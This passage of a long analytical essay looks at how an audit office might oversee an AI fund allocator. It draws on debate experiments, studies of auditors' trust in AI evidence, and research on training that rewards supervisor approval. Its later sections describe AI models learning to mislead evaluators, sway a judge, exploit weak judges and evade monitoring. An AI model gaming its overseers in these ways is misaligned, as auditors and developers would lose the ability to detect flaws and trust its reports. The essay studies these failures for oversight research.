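The judges in those experiments were AI models. In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) also tested people, collecting 507 judgments from them in five experiments. The questions covered ten scientific and technological developments, such as supersonic aircraft and images of black holes. Each participant first chose between two statements, one true and one false. For example, one statement was that the United States banned supersonic passenger flights in the 1970s and so held back an existing market, and the other was that it paid for research into such flights and then lost interest. The participant then read a debate between two copies of Claude Opus 4.5, each making three short arguments, and chose again. The researchers asked participants not to look anything up.

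In the main debate experiment, with 92 people, accuracy rose from 41.3% to 57.6%. Nineteen people changed from the false statement to the true one, and four changed the other way. In the consultancy experiment, 80 people could question a single model that defended one of the statements. Sixteen of them changed to the true statement and 18 to the false one, so accuracy fell from 51% to 49%. Their average confidence still rose from 57% to 73%, more than it did after a debate. Auditors who interview the allocator could likewise become more confident without becoming more accurate, though these consultants often had to defend a falsehood and an honest allocator would not.

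The accuracy people reached is less impressive than the gain. With 92 people, 57.6% has a margin of error of about ten points, so it could be due to chance. Two further groups read debates in the same way before discussing them with others. Across all three groups, roughly 320 people, accuracy rose from about 48% to 59%. The final accuracy is clearly better than guessing, and the gain of about ten points is probably a fairer estimate than the first group's sixteen. People still answered about two in five questions wrong, though anyone with a search engine could have settled them.

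Accuracy after a debate also depends on what people believed beforehand. Carro and colleagues balanced the groups so that about half the participants started with a false general belief, such as that supersonic aircraft had never existed. In the main experiment, the debate raised accuracy from 20% to 44% among those participants, and from 62% to 70% among those who started with the right belief. The first group improved more but was still wrong more often than right, and an auditor with a mistaken theory of inflation may be in the same position.

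Ten topics are a narrow base, and the researchers wrote the statements themselves without having experts verify them. The questions were also simple in form. A participant who had heard of Concorde could see at once which debater was making things up about supersonic flight. Few auditors would know an equally decisive fact about the future relationship between bonds and shares.

AI judges gave mixed results on the same material. GPT-5.2 improved from 85% to 90% after debates, while Claude Sonnet 4 dropped from 85% to 79%, a change that may be due to chance. Gemma-3-4B, a small model, fell from 72% to 48%. Carro and colleagues suggest that the stronger models already knew most of the answers, so they had little to learn from a debate. An office that wanted an AI system to read debates for its auditors would have to test that system first.

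### Panels of judges

Carro and colleagues got their best human result, 65.3%, from groups of three whose votes were weighted by confidence. They formed the 72 groups afterwards from people who had read the same debate. Simple majority voting reached 62.5%. Before the debates, the confidence-weighted votes would have been right 45.8% of the time.

Much of this improvement is arithmetic. If each of three people has a 60% chance of being right, independently of the others, the majority is right with probability

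0.6³ + 3 × 0.6² × 0.4 = 0.648

The calculation fails when people share a mistake. In half of the groups, most members began with the false general belief, and after reading the debate, those groups' weighted votes were right only 44% of the time, compared with 86% for the other half.

Discussion did not make small groups of people more accurate than voting alone. When they talked for three to ten minutes after reading a debate, their accuracy went from 63% to 62%. Discussion sometimes made AI judges less accurate. Panels of three copies of one model, forced to agree, dropped from 49% to 44%. In panels of copies that did not have to agree, a lone judge who was right gave way to the majority more often than a lone judge who was wrong. Discussion did help mixed panels of seven judges, drawn at random from five models, which improved from 58% to 64%, though the researchers had also given those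 judges different personas. An audit office could easily apply these findings by having several auditors with different training in economics record a verdict and a confidence before they talk to each other.

### Reducing a dispute to one point

Debaters who are losing a dispute have a reason to widen it. In *Collaborative Disagreement Resolution for Scalable Oversight*, Jiang, Chen and colleagues (2026) had models try to narrow it instead. Two expert models that had given different answers to a graduate-level question looked together for the *crux*, the premise or step their disagreement depended on. Each could then keep its answer or adopt the other's. After at most five rounds, a much weaker model read the exchange and gave the final answer.

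The researchers used 620 questions on which one expert model was right and the other wrong.

| Method | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Weak judge alone | 19.6% |
| Debate | 49.2% |
| Two consultants who never interact | 57.0% |
| Disagreement resolution | 62.1% |
| The better expert model alone | 64.6% |

Tossing a coin between the two experts would have scored 50%, so debate gave these judges no ability to tell which expert was right. Disagreement resolution did better, but the judge contributed little. The experts reached agreement in all but 12 cases, and one of the judges, GPT-4o-mini, then adopted their joint answer 605 times out of 607. The method therefore mostly measures which expert concedes. With one pair of models, on the hardest questions, the expert with the right answer conceded so often that accuracy fell below 40%, compared with 57% for consultants who never interacted.

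An auditor should therefore be wary of letting the allocator and its critic settle their differences first. She would receive a joint recommendation and, like GPT-4o-mini, would probably approve it. Jiang and colleagues also assume that both models are honest. Their search for a crux is still worth borrowing if the process stops once the crux is found. The office could require the allocator and the critic to write down the single point on which they differ, and leave that point to the auditor. It is unclear how well this would work, because only a dozen disputes in the experiment reached the judge.

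### Two objections to the toll roads

Whether narrowing a dispute helps depends on the point that remains. *Human–LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (Zhang, Foster and Sedoc, 2026) sets out when a series of small checks justifies accepting a claim that the reviewer could not have produced. Each check must have a known chance of exposing a false claim, whatever the model replies. The paper's example is a conference schedule that supposedly has no conflicts. If the schedule must meet J requirements and breaks at least one, checking a randomly chosen requirement exposes the problem with probability at least 1/J.

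Random checks are slow when flaws are rare. Suppose the files behind a proposal contain 1,000 figures and one is wrong. An auditor who checks 100 at random has a 10% chance of finding it. Checking more figures also gives the auditor more chances to make mistakes, a drawback that Zhang and colleagues include in their model. If she wrongly faults a correct figure one time in a hundred, 100 checks will produce at least one false alarm in 63% of sound proposals. If a critic names the suspect figure, she only has to check that one. She does not have to trust the critic, since a false objection takes only the time she needs to check it.

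Here is an invented objection of that kind. The mandate caps unlisted infrastructure at 5% of the fund. The allocator states that the fund holds 2.6% and that buying the toll roads will bring this to 4.6%. The critic objects that the allocator has left out two ports, worth 0.7% of the fund, which it had listed as property. The auditor reads the mandate's definition of infrastructure, asks the custodian bank what the ports are worth, and adds up

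2.6% + 2.0% + 0.7% = 5.3%

If the definition includes ports, the purchase breaches the limit and the auditor can make a finding; otherwise, she can dismiss the objection. She doesn't need an opinion on toll roads, and she could defend either conclusion before parliament.

Now suppose the critic objects to the forecast instead. The allocator assumes that toll revenue will grow by 2% a year for the next 20 years, and the critic thinks 1% is more realistic. Say the roads will bring in NOK 100 million next year, the right to collect tolls lasts 20 years, and the fund discounts future income at 6% a year. Ignoring running costs, the value in millions of kroner is

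100/(0.06 − g) × [1 − ((1 + g)/1.06)²⁰]

where g is the growth rate. At 2% growth the roads are worth about NOK 1,342 million, and at 1% about NOK 1,239 million. If the price is NOK 1,300 million, the allocator is right to buy and the critic is right to object, each on its own assumption. The two systems have reduced their dispute to one number, and no document in existence can tell the auditor which number is correct. Zhang and colleagues' guarantees cover only statements that are definitely true or false, which "2% is a reasonable assumption" is not.

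The auditor may still be able to check parts of the objection. The critic might point out that revenue from these roads has grown by 0.8% a year since 2006, or that the allocator assumed 1.2% for a similar road last spring. The auditor can verify both. If they are true and the allocator has offered no reason for expecting faster growth, she can fault the proposal for lacking a justification without forecasting growth herself. Døskeland and Sjuve did much the same when they tested whether NBIM's stated reason for holding fewer shares was consistent with the rest of the portfolio. But if the allocator replies that a new port will bring more lorries, the auditor must again choose between two experts who both know more than she does.

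### Testing a critic before relying on it

An independent critic is likely to raise an audit office's detection rate only if the critic finds kinds of flaw that the auditors miss and the auditors can check its objections against records. A critic with the same overall detection rate as the auditors could still be valuable if, for example, it understood construction contracts and they did not.

An office could test this prediction on old proposals whose flaws outside experts have already identified and sorted into two kinds. Records can settle the first kind, such as breached limits and misreported figures, while the second kind, such as doubtful growth assumptions, rests on judgment. One group of auditors would review only the proposals, and another would also receive a single written critique of each. The office would score the critic's own verdicts too. If the prediction is right, the critiques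 will help auditors catch many more flaws of the first kind but hardly any more of the second. The prediction would be wrong if detection rose as much for the second kind with no increase in false alarms, or if the critiques helped auditors even though the critic was no better than they were at finding either kind of flaw.

Carro and colleagues' results suggest that the second condition may be too strict. Their participants moved towards the truth without any records to consult, presumably because some of the arguments fitted things they already knew. Auditors know a good deal about companies, contracts and public money, so they might benefit in the same way on matters close to that knowledge. But the judges in Jiang and colleagues' study knew very little about the graduate-level questions they were given, and even after the debate they could only guess which expert was right.

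The experiment by Elasky and colleagues resembles an audit. The judge sees the whole proposal, knows less than the proposer, and has to accept or reject one answer that the proposer chose, while the critic is free to agree with it. The main difference is that a program either passes its tests or fails them. Elasky and colleagues say they have not shown that the method works where correctness is harder to establish. Their proposers were also wrong far more often than the one time in ten imagined for the allocator. Carro and colleagues' judges were human, as auditors are, but had no professional training and read only a few hundred words from each side. Auditors might also give an objection less weight if they knew that an AI system had written it.

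Finding a suitable critic could be the hardest part. In Elasky and colleagues' experiment, the critic was the same model as the proposer and therefore equally capable. An audit office would need a system nearly as capable as the AI manager, but a copy of the manager might share its errors. None of these experiments trained the models to persuade the judge, and such training might change how they argue. A human critic avoids some of these problems, and Norway's finance ministry already hires finance professors in a similar role. However, human critics can do this only while they can still follow the manager's reasoning.

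## Professional auditors who receive evidence from an AI system

In experiments, practising auditors gave evidence that contradicted a company's managers less weight when it came from an AI system than when the same evidence came from human specialists. This suggests that an audit office's staff may be more likely to discount an AI critic's objections than to accept them too readily. Participants in Recchia and colleagues' study, by contrast, trusted an AI too readily when they were checking its answers.

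### A $28 million disagreement about bad loans

*Complex Estimates and Auditor Reliance on Artificial Intelligence*, a working paper by Joe, Commerford and colleagues (2019), describes a study in which 170 senior associates at the four largest accounting firms (the Big 4), with about four years' experience on average, received an invented case. The disputed figure was a client bank's loan-loss allowance, the amount it sets aside for loans it does not expect to recover in full. A larger allowance lowers reported profit, so managers have a reason to keep it small.

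The audit firm's own evidence implied that the bank had overstated its profit by $28 million. The firm and the bank disagreed about the value of the collateral, the property the bank could sell if borrowers stopped paying. Property prices had risen since the last appraisals, and the bank had raised its valuations by more than the audit firm thought justified. The bank's managers were confident in their method and preferred not to change the figure.

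Joe and colleagues gave auditors evidence from either the audit firm's human valuation specialists or its AI system. The case described the accuracy of both sources, and the firm's approval of them, in the same words. The researchers also varied whether the bank had updated its property values by relying on the judgment of its loan officers and analysts or by applying published price indices to every property. Each auditor then recommended an adjustment. Anyone who fully accepted the firm's evidence would have proposed $28 million.

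| How the bank valued the property | Average adjustment, human specialists' evidence | Average adjustment, AI system's evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Loan officers' judgment | $22.1 million (79% of the difference) | $19.9 million (71%) |
| Published price indices | $19.8 million (71%) | $11.2 million (40%) |

When the bank had used price indices, auditors who received contrary evidence from the AI system proposed adjustments little more than half as large as those proposed by auditors who received it from the specialists. The source of the evidence made no reliable difference when the bank had relied on its loan officers.

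The indices made the bank's estimate look objective, but managers could still change every valuation by choosing a different index. The managers had used only the two most aggressive of the three indices that the audit firm examined. Auditors rated the bank's evidence more highly when it came from indices, regardless of where the contrary evidence came from. But this higher rating led to reliably smaller adjustments only among auditors who received the contrary evidence from the AI system.

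*Algorithm aversion* is the tendency to discount a computer's advice more heavily than the same advice from a person. Joe and colleagues cite earlier experiments in which people gave less weight to share-price forecasts if they believed a computer model had produced them. The auditors in the bank case worried more about the AI system's expertise than about the specialists'. They also thought managers would be harder to persuade with its evidence, but the result held when the researchers adjusted for each of these worries.

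The role of the price indices is less certain than the table suggests. Of the 199 auditors who completed the case, the researchers excluded 29 who misremembered the source of the evidence or the bank's method. Twelve came from the group that averaged $11.2 million and three from the group that averaged $22.1 million. Such uneven exclusions can make the groups less comparable. With all 199 included, there is no longer reliable evidence that the bank's method changes how much auditors discount an AI system.

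The general discount on AI evidence is probably the safer finding. In *Man Versus Machine*, the published version of the study, Commerford, Dennis and colleagues (2022) report that auditors with AI evidence proposed smaller adjustments, particularly when managers had used relatively objective inputs. But only 4% of the participants in the working paper had used AI in an audit, and Joe and colleagues acknowledge that attitudes could change with experience.

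### Auditors overlook human specialists too

Even when the evidence came from human specialists, auditors proposed only 71% to 79% of the full adjustment. Some compromise is reasonable, since nobody knows exactly what the property was worth. But inspectors and researchers have often found that auditors use specialists' work badly.

Auditing standards encourage the use of specialists on certain conditions. ISA 620, an international standard, and AS 1210, an American one, require the auditor to assess an outside specialist's competence and objectivity and to evaluate the specialist's work. ISA 620, like INTOSAI, leaves sole responsibility for the opinion with the auditor. The Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB) sets rules for the auditors of companies listed in the United States and inspects their work. Its *Auditing Standards* include AS 2501, which covers figures like the loan-loss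 allowance. Even with a specialist's help, auditors must evaluate whether the company's significant assumptions behind such figures are reasonable.

ISA 620 and AS 1210 define a specialist as a person or an organisation, so an AI critic doesn't qualify. An audit office would probably have to treat the critic as a tool and establish its reliability itself. Some conditions for specialists would still make sense. To meet the objectivity condition, the office could require that the critic and the allocator come from different developers.

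Auditors give specialists' evidence too little weight in some cases and too much in others. According to Joe and colleagues, PCAOB inspections found that auditors often failed to consider contrary evidence from valuation specialists. Interviews by the accounting researcher Emily Griffith suggested that auditors sometimes discounted, or even altered, specialists' evidence that did not fit their own view. In *Evidence Specificity and Auditors’ Heuristic Responses to Human and Non-Human Specialists*, Commerford and Holman (2022) cite research showing that auditors accept specialists' conclusions without testing the data and assumptions behind them.

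These mistakes may have the same cause. An auditor who reads only the conclusion of a specialist's memo cannot judge how strong it is, so she may accept it when it supports the managers and set it aside when it does not. A 2019 notice about AS 2501 on GovInfo, a US government website, warns that auditors may anchor on management's estimate and give too much weight to evidence that confirms it.

The auditor's opinion of the client also matters. Griffith (2014), in *The Role of Valuation Specialists in Auditing Complex Estimates*, found that the caveats specialists attach to their own results improved the judgments of auditors who thought the client less credible, but auditors who thought it more credible discounted the caveats and judged a biased estimate to be more reasonable. Similarly, if an allocator has a good record, auditors might pay less attention to warnings about its few flawed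 proposals.

According to *Division of Labor Between Auditors and Valuation Specialists*, recent amendments to the American standards are unlikely to change practice much, partly because they do not require auditors to learn valuation. Specialists will still do the key analysis, and auditors will still make the decision. In an office with an AI critic, the critic would likewise analyse the inflation model, and the auditor, who may not understand the model, would decide whether to make a finding.

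### What makes auditors rely on an AI system

Commerford and Holman tested whether a fuller explanation changes how much auditors rely on evidence from an AI system. They gave 98 audit managers a case in which the audit firm's evidence indicated that an insurer had set aside $28 million too little for future claims. The evidence came from either a human specialist or an AI system, with either a brief outline of the method and assumptions or a detailed account. With the brief outline, auditors proposed smaller adjustments when the evidence came from the AI system. The detailed account made them rely more on the AI system and less on the human specialist, so they relied on the two about equally.

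Commerford and Holman think the auditors who received more detail were judging the evidence itself instead of reacting to its source. The drop in reliance on human specialists fits that explanation, because a longer memo gives readers more to question. This is a reason for an audit office to ask a critic for a full written argument, not just a verdict or risk score.

The description of an AI system also affects how much auditors rely on it. In *Reliance on Algorithmic Estimates*, Ulla and Commerford (2023) had auditors assess a company's valuation of a patent with help from their firm's algorithm. Some auditors read that the algorithm learned from new data, and others that it was static. When economic conditions made the patent hard to value, auditors proposed larger adjustments if they had read that the algorithm learned. Greater uncertainty reduced auditors' reliance on the static algorithm,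 but Ulla and Commerford found no such effect for the learning one. They found the same preference in a second experiment, whose participants played accounting managers.

This preference makes sense if an algorithm learns well. But each change to an allocator makes its track record less relevant, so auditors could trust it more even as the evidence for it gets weaker. Developers also choose how to describe their systems, and Ulla said in an interview for Gies Business' *Study* (2025) that a firm's description can significantly influence how much people rely on a system.

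Telling auditors an AI system's measured accuracy rate may increase their trust in it less than an audit office would hope. Aghazadeh, Lambert and Ulla (2023), in *Differences in Algorithm Reliance for Operating and Reporting Decisions*, studied company managers who learned that their source of advice had a high but imperfect accuracy rate. Learning this increased managers' reliance on an algorithm less than it increased their reliance on a person, especially when the decision concerned financial reporting.

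*Control issues* (Commerford, Eilifsen and colleagues, 2024) examines another option, letting auditors supply some of the AI system's inputs. An auditor who chose the inflation assumption herself might find the result easier to accept, but her assumption could still be wrong.

Some of the resistance may have more to do with the auditors than with AI. Peecher, Pietsch and colleagues (2026), in *What’s Really Behind AI Aversion in Auditing?*, asked experienced auditors to rank their professional skills. Most ranked analytical thinking near the top and data analytics and IT near the bottom. They then wrote about either their strongest or their weakest skills before judging a client's choice of discount rate, the yearly rate at which an investor marks down future income. A low rate can greatly increase an asset's value. In the earlier toll-road calculation, with 2% growth, lowering the rate from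 6% to 5% raises the roads' value from NOK 1,342 million to about NOK 1,467 million.

A human specialist told every auditor that the client's rate was aggressive, and the advice differed only in how heavily the specialist had relied on AI. Auditors who had written about their weakest skills discounted the advice that relied heavily on AI, considered the specialist less competent and were more willing to accept the client's rate. Those who had written about their strongest skills did not discount it. In a second experiment, auditors who had written about their strongest skills gave it more weight than those who had written about a neutral subject. Moone (2026), in the University of Illinois article *Study*, reports that the neutral subject was the journey to work and that the researchers recruited the auditors from major Dutch firms.

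Peecher and colleagues interpret the discounting of AI-based advice as self-defence. Experienced auditors constantly hear that they need digital skills, and rejecting the advice protects their confidence in the skills they already have. This explanation is plausible, and an audit office could easily try the writing exercise. But the exercise makes auditors more receptive to AI-based advice, and an office also needs them to distinguish good advice from bad.

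None of these experiments with auditors varied whether the AI system was right, so they measure how willing auditors are to act on its evidence, but not how well they distinguish good evidence from bad. A more detailed memo or greater confidence might lead auditors to uphold more of a critic's invented objections as well as more of its sound ones.

These experiments also used AI systems that deliver a finished estimate. Holmstrom and Peters propose two experiments on auditors who use generative AI for part of their work in *How Does Generative AI Automation Affect Auditors’ Motivation and Judgment Quality?* Some auditors would complete a task on loan losses themselves, while others would ask the AI to do it. The researchers predict that handing over the task will reduce auditors' motivation and worsen their judgment on the next one. If they are right, an office that automated its checks of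 holdings and limits could weaken its staff's judgment of the allocator's reasoning.

### When both sides use AI

*How do financial executives respond to the use of artificial intelligence* (Estep, Griffith and MacKenzie, 2024) is the experiment that came closest to having AI on both sides, but its judges were company executives rather than auditors. In it, 115 executives had to settle the value of a fictional company's patent. The company's valuation came from either human specialists or an AI system, and so did the auditor's. The executives rated how reasonable the auditor's figure was and decided how far to move towards it.

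According to the Wisconsin School of Business' summary, *Are Financial Managers Ready to Act on AI Audit Data?* (2026), executives whose company used human specialists found the auditor's figure about equally reasonable whether a person or an AI system had produced it. Those whose company used AI found the figure more reasonable when it came from an AI system and moved nearly 20% closer to it, a difference of just over $1 million in the patent's value.

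These executives showed the opposite of algorithm aversion, arguably against their interests. Estep told Emory Business' *The Use of AI in Financial Reporting* that managers have an incentive to keep figures optimistic, yet accepted the auditors' adjustments. If familiarity explains this, auditors who work with an AI critic every day might come to trust its objections more, but they might also come to trust the allocator's proposals more. The experiment cannot show which effect would be larger.

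Auditors rarely face this situation today, because people still make most of the judgments that companies report. Gabe Nachand of the accounting firm Baker Tilly said in July 2026 that banks mainly use AI for routine work, such as updating property values, and typically not to decide how large the loan-loss allowance should be (Thomson Reuters, *Banks Are Using AI to Review Loans*, 2026).

Laypeople seem to trust AI too much and auditors too little, but both errors leave the original answer in place. Recchia and colleagues' participants often kept the AI's wrong answer after looking for evidence against it. The auditors in the bank case kept much of the managers' estimate despite strong evidence against it. Either error would lead an audit office to approve too many flawed proposals.

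When the allocator and the critic are both AI systems, the outcome depends on why people make these errors. If auditors distrust machines in general, they will probably discount the allocator as well as the critic, and the two effects could roughly cancel out. If they mainly anchor on the answer they are reviewing, they will still favour the allocator.

A third possibility is that auditors drop their usual suspicion of managers when the manager is an AI. An auditor knows that a bank's managers may want higher profits, whereas an AI allocator has no bonus to protect. She might therefore treat its proposals as neutral calculations, even though its developer chooses its data and assumptions. The auditors in the bank case similarly gave the price indices too much credit.

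### An AI critic's objections in an audit office

These experiments suggest that auditors will uphold fewer sound objections when an AI critic writes them than when a finance professor does. The difference should be largest when people manage the fund and their proposals look systematic. It will probably be smaller with an AI allocator, because any general distrust of machines would count against both the allocator and the critic.

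Suppose the critic correctly objects to 15 of the 20 flawed proposals. Auditors would stop about 11 of the flawed proposals if they upheld 71% of those objections, and 6 if they upheld 40%. These percentages are the two averages from the bank case with price indices. They are only a rough guide to how many objections auditors would uphold, because they measure the share of a sum of money that auditors accepted.

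An audit office could test the prediction with invented proposals, some sound and some flawed, each with a written objection. It would tell some auditors that a finance professor wrote the objections and others that an AI system did. It would also vary whether the proposals were attributed to human managers or an AI allocator. The prediction would be wrong if auditors upheld as many sound objections attributed to the AI as to the professor. The office would also include false objections to see whether any extra caution helped auditors tell them from sound ones.

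The source of an objection matters less if auditors check the objection's factual claims against records, as with the two ports. In the bank case, an auditor could have confirmed that the managers had left out the third price index and asked them why.

These experiments are relevant to a public audit mainly because the participants were practising auditors who weighed a manager's uncertain estimate against contrary evidence from their own side, without learning the correct answer. But they worked for firms that depend on clients' fees, which gave them a reason to avoid disputes. A public audit office doesn't depend on the fund for its income, so its staff may be readier to object. The participants could also question the manager's figure without doubting their own understanding of what a loan-loss allowance was for, while auditors of an allocator may be less sure that they understand what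 they are questioning.

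## Systems trained to win the supervisor's approval

In most of the experiments so far, the supervisor's judgments didn't change the strong model. An allocator's developer, however, could treat each audit verdict as a reward and train the system to produce more of whatever auditors approve. Chatbot developers do something similar, called *reinforcement learning from human feedback* (RLHF). In the weak-label training described earlier, a model learns to reproduce verdicts on a fixed set of questions. Here the system writes its own proposals, tries variations, and learns to repeat what auditors approve, including any flaws in those proposals.

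### Cleaner audits and more flaws

Suppose the allocator makes 200 proposals a year, of three kinds. Each round of training makes a kind more or less common in proportion to how often auditors approve it. All the figures are invented.

| Kind of proposal | Share auditors reject | Number before training | Number after ten rounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sound | 20% | 180 | 153 |
| Flawed in a way auditors recognise | 70% | 10 | 0 |
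| Flawed but convincing | 5% | 10 | 47 |

Before training, auditors catch seven or eight of the 20 flawed proposals. After training, they catch two or three of 47, so their detection rate drops from about 38% to 5%, even though no auditor has become less careful. Yet the allocator's audit record improves, with auditors approving 167 proposals a year instead of 157.

This happens because the convincing flawed proposals win approval more often than the sound ones. They might win more often if, for example, an honest toll-road proposal admits that its traffic forecast is uncertain and a flawed one does not. If auditors rejected convincing flawed proposals 20% of the time too, ten rounds would leave only about 11 flawed proposals. That would resemble the earlier example, in which training on verdicts helped the fund but lowered the detection rate.

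Researchers call it *reward hacking* when a system raises its reward without getting better at the task, as the nine research agents did when they found shortcuts to a higher score. Real training doesn't follow a rule as simple as the one in this example, so researchers have had to measure how much reward hacking it produces.

### More approval, same accuracy

*Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) tested whether RLHF makes a model's errors harder for people to catch. In a reading task, a small language model chose between two answers to a question about a long passage and argued for its choice. Evaluators had the passage and three minutes to decide which answer was right. In a programming task, another small model wrote a program, and evaluators had ten minutes to judge it and could run their own tests. The researchers hired 35 experienced readers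 and 10 students who knew the programming language, and compared their verdicts with known answers to 250 questions per task. Evaluators did not know whether an answer came from the model before or after RLHF.

Having people judge the output at every step of training would have cost too much, so the researchers automated the judging. For the reading task, they tried two reward models, one trained on people's judgments of similar answers and the other on people's general preferences between chatbot replies. For the programming task, they rewarded any program that passed the two easiest tests, because a pilot study had shown that evaluators mostly relied on a few simple tests.

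| Task and source of reward | Rise in approvals | Evaluators' verdicts that were wrong | Wrong answers that evaluators approved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reading, judgments of similar answers | 6.0 points | 42.9% before, 58.5% after | 41.0% before, 65.1% after |
| Reading, general preferences | 9.4 points | 40.8% before, 48.2% after | 46.7% before, 70.2% after |
| Programming, two easy tests | 14.3 points | 31.3% before, 45.7% after | 29.6% before, 47.9% after |

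The models' real accuracy barely improved. The evaluators' detection rate fell by 18 to 24 points, and in the first row they were wrong more than half the time.

On the programming task, the evaluators spent slightly longer on the trained model's work and wrote slightly more tests, so they had not become lazy. But the trained model's wrong programs could pass every test an evaluator wrote, while the untrained model's wrong programs usually failed the first one. Training had also made the programs harder to read. When Wen and colleagues rewarded actual correctness instead, accuracy rose and the models misled people far less often.

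The size of these effects is now in doubt. Chandna, Fluri and Carroll (2026), in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, examined the code and found that the training software had cut the reading passages very short. They estimate that this made 86% to 88% of the questions unanswerable. The reward model was never given the passage, which the original paper's first author told them was deliberate. Because the model usually couldn't find the right answer and the reward model couldn't recognise it, there was little for the model to learn except persuasion. The software had also truncated about a third of the programming problems.

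Chandna and colleagues fixed one of the three set-ups, the reading task with general preferences, and switched to a newer model. Accuracy then rose from 49% to 72% during training, and the reward hacking disappeared. It also disappeared when they used the newer model with the shortened passages, though the model learned very little in that case. They did not repeat the human study, and they accept that training on human approval creates an incentive to mislead.

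The percentages in the table are therefore a poor guide to what an audit office should expect. But the missing passage is less strange in an audit than in ordinary chatbot training, because a reward model that scores arguments without seeing the passage is in much the same position as an auditor who scores an inflation model she can't assess. The difference is that the allocator would know the relevant economics, while the model in the experiment usually couldn't have known the answer. Neither team tested a system that can find the right answer under a supervisor that can't recognise it. Such a system might still tend to give right answers, but its reward would do nothing to preserve that tendency.

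### Training with a critic present

A critic can improve a weak judge's verdicts on a model that isn't being trained on those verdicts. Two studies from 2026 added a critic to the training itself. In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) trained a Gemini model to solve mathematics problems and win the approval of a judge, a smaller Gemini model that did not change during training. The solver began slightly below the judge's level and soon overtook it.

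The baseline was reinforcement learning from AI feedback (RLAIF), in which the judge read only the solution. In debate training, a critic argued that the solution was wrong before the judge voted. One model learned to be both solver and critic. The judge voted eight times on each solution, and the solver and critic split the reward in proportion to the votes. If six votes favoured the solver, the solver earned 0.75 and the critic 0.25.

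In the baseline, the solver's reward kept rising after its accuracy began to fall. It had learned to sway the judge's verdict in ways unrelated to mathematics. One of these tactics appeared in about 90% of its solutions when training was 30% complete, and in almost all of them by 60%. The judge's written assessments shrank from 3,000 words to 500 and became more superficial. With a critic, the judge remained able to tell right answers from wrong ones for much longer, and the solver kept its peak accuracy.

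That peak was 74.7%, against 72.6% in the baseline and 77.3% when the researchers rewarded correct answers directly. With the baseline in the weak supervisor's place, the PGR is

(74.7 − 72.6) / (77.3 − 72.6) ≈ 0.45

The stability matters more than the two-point gain, because a developer without an answer key can't easily tell when to stop training. Some of that stability may have come from slower learning, since the researchers cut the learning rate by three quarters for debate training and used only half of each batch to teach the model to solve problems.

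Debate training also needed limits on the critic, because critics who could write as much as they liked won almost every debate with long criticisms. Kenton and colleagues therefore capped critiques at 50 to 150 words. They think a critic will exploit the judge unless the rules prevent it. A drawback of the cap is that a subtle flaw in an inflation model may take more than 150 words to explain.

Rewards affected the models' behavior more than instructions did. The critic had instructions to confirm correct solutions, but it received more reward when the judge rejected them, and by late in training it rarely conceded that a solution was correct. In another test, the solver had instructions to give wrong answers, but after training for the judge's approval it went back to solving the problems. A mandate that orders the allocator to be candid with auditors may therefore have little effect if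 the allocator's training rewards something else.

The researchers also weakened the judge by stopping it from reasoning privately and limiting its verdict to 50 words. A single critique then gave less protection, but letting the solver reply restored accuracy almost to the normal judge's level. Elasky and colleagues had found replies useless, but they had not trained their models to win. An office that commissions only a single written critique might need to let the allocator reply once it starts learning from the office's verdicts.

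*Research update: RL on debate games shows proposal accuracy uplift alongside judge hacking* (Wells, Velja and colleagues, 2026) also used mathematics tasks. With a weak judge, solvers that faced a critic became more accurate than solvers that did not. But after about 50 steps of training in the longer version of the debate, the judge began to reject more and more correct solutions because the critic had learned to condemn everything in harsh language. The solver continued to improve anyway.

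In an auditor's terms, the proposals got better while the false-alarm rate rose sharply. A developer who cares only about the proposals might accept that, but an audit office could not, because it reports its verdicts to parliament.

Wells and colleagues blame the rules of the debate, which gave the critic the last word and no reward for honesty. They caution against reading much into the accuracy gain because they ran each set-up only once and worked harder on the instructions for debate than on those for the comparison. Carro and colleagues, who cite both training studies, say that preventing exploitation of the judge is an open challenge.

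Researchers also disagree about whether the critic must learn alongside the system it criticises. In Kenton and colleagues' early trials, fixed critics did no better than the baseline. In *Debate with self-play best-of-N optimization*, Gould, Martin and colleagues (2026) imitated training by generating many answers and selecting those the judge preferred, and found no measurable benefit from also optimising the critic. If fixed critics become less effective, an audit office would have to retrain its critic whenever the developer retrained the allocator.

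### When the audit decides budget or autonomy

A developer can get a similar effect without using audit verdicts in training. Suppose the finance ministry lets the allocator manage more of the fund after two years without a serious finding. The developer then has a reason to keep the versions that do well in audits, and to adjust data and presentation until the findings stop. A budget that depends on clean audits creates the same incentive. These choices select for approval, though more slowly than training does.

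Even with only two hundred verdicts a year, a developer could train a reward model on them and let the allocator practise against it as often as necessary. The allocator may also learn a lot from a few exploitable verdicts. When Kenton and colleagues cut the number of training problems to a fifth, they concluded that skill at convincing a judge carries over to new problems more easily than skill at mathematics. They suggest that a judge's weaknesses may be much the same from one question to the next. A style of forecast that reassures auditors about toll roads would probably reassure them about power grids too.

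An office may be unable to rely on reading the allocator's reasoning instead of judging its proposals. OpenAI reported in its *Safety overview* (2026) that its GPT-6 Astra model's written reasoning is harder to monitor than its predecessor's, though the evidence came largely from tests in which OpenAI told the model to evade monitoring.

### Keeping findings out of training

One reply is to forbid the developer from training on audit findings. MacDermott defends a similar separation in *Validating against a misalignment detector is very different to training against one*. In his example, Bob is looking for a French speaker. If he asks passers-by to translate a phrase, the first to succeed will probably speak French. But if he puts up a poster offering £1,000,000 for a translation of the phrase, people who speak no French will look it up, so he can't tell from a correct answer whether someone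 speaks French.

A ministry could use audits in the first way. Developers would build several allocators independently, the office would audit them all, and the ministry would appoint one that passed without telling anyone what the others had done wrong. Suppose one allocator in ten is reliable, and the audit passes 90% of reliable allocators and 10% of unreliable ones. An allocator that passes then has a 50% chance of being reliable. But MacDermott concedes that if only 1% of systems are good and they are just twice as likely to pass, a pass raises the chance to only 2%. An office with a low detection rate could easily be in that position.

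The main drawback of secrecy is that known errors persist. Suppose the allocator misjudges inflation in ten proposals a year, and auditors catch and block seven. Three bad investments still go through every year, or 30 in a decade, and a correction after the first year might have prevented most of them. Redwood Research's *To be legible, evidence of misalignment probably has to be behavioral* argues similarly that AI developers who can detect misalignment, meaning that a system pursues aims its makers did not intend, can test remedies against the detector. This is more useful when the detector is more robust.

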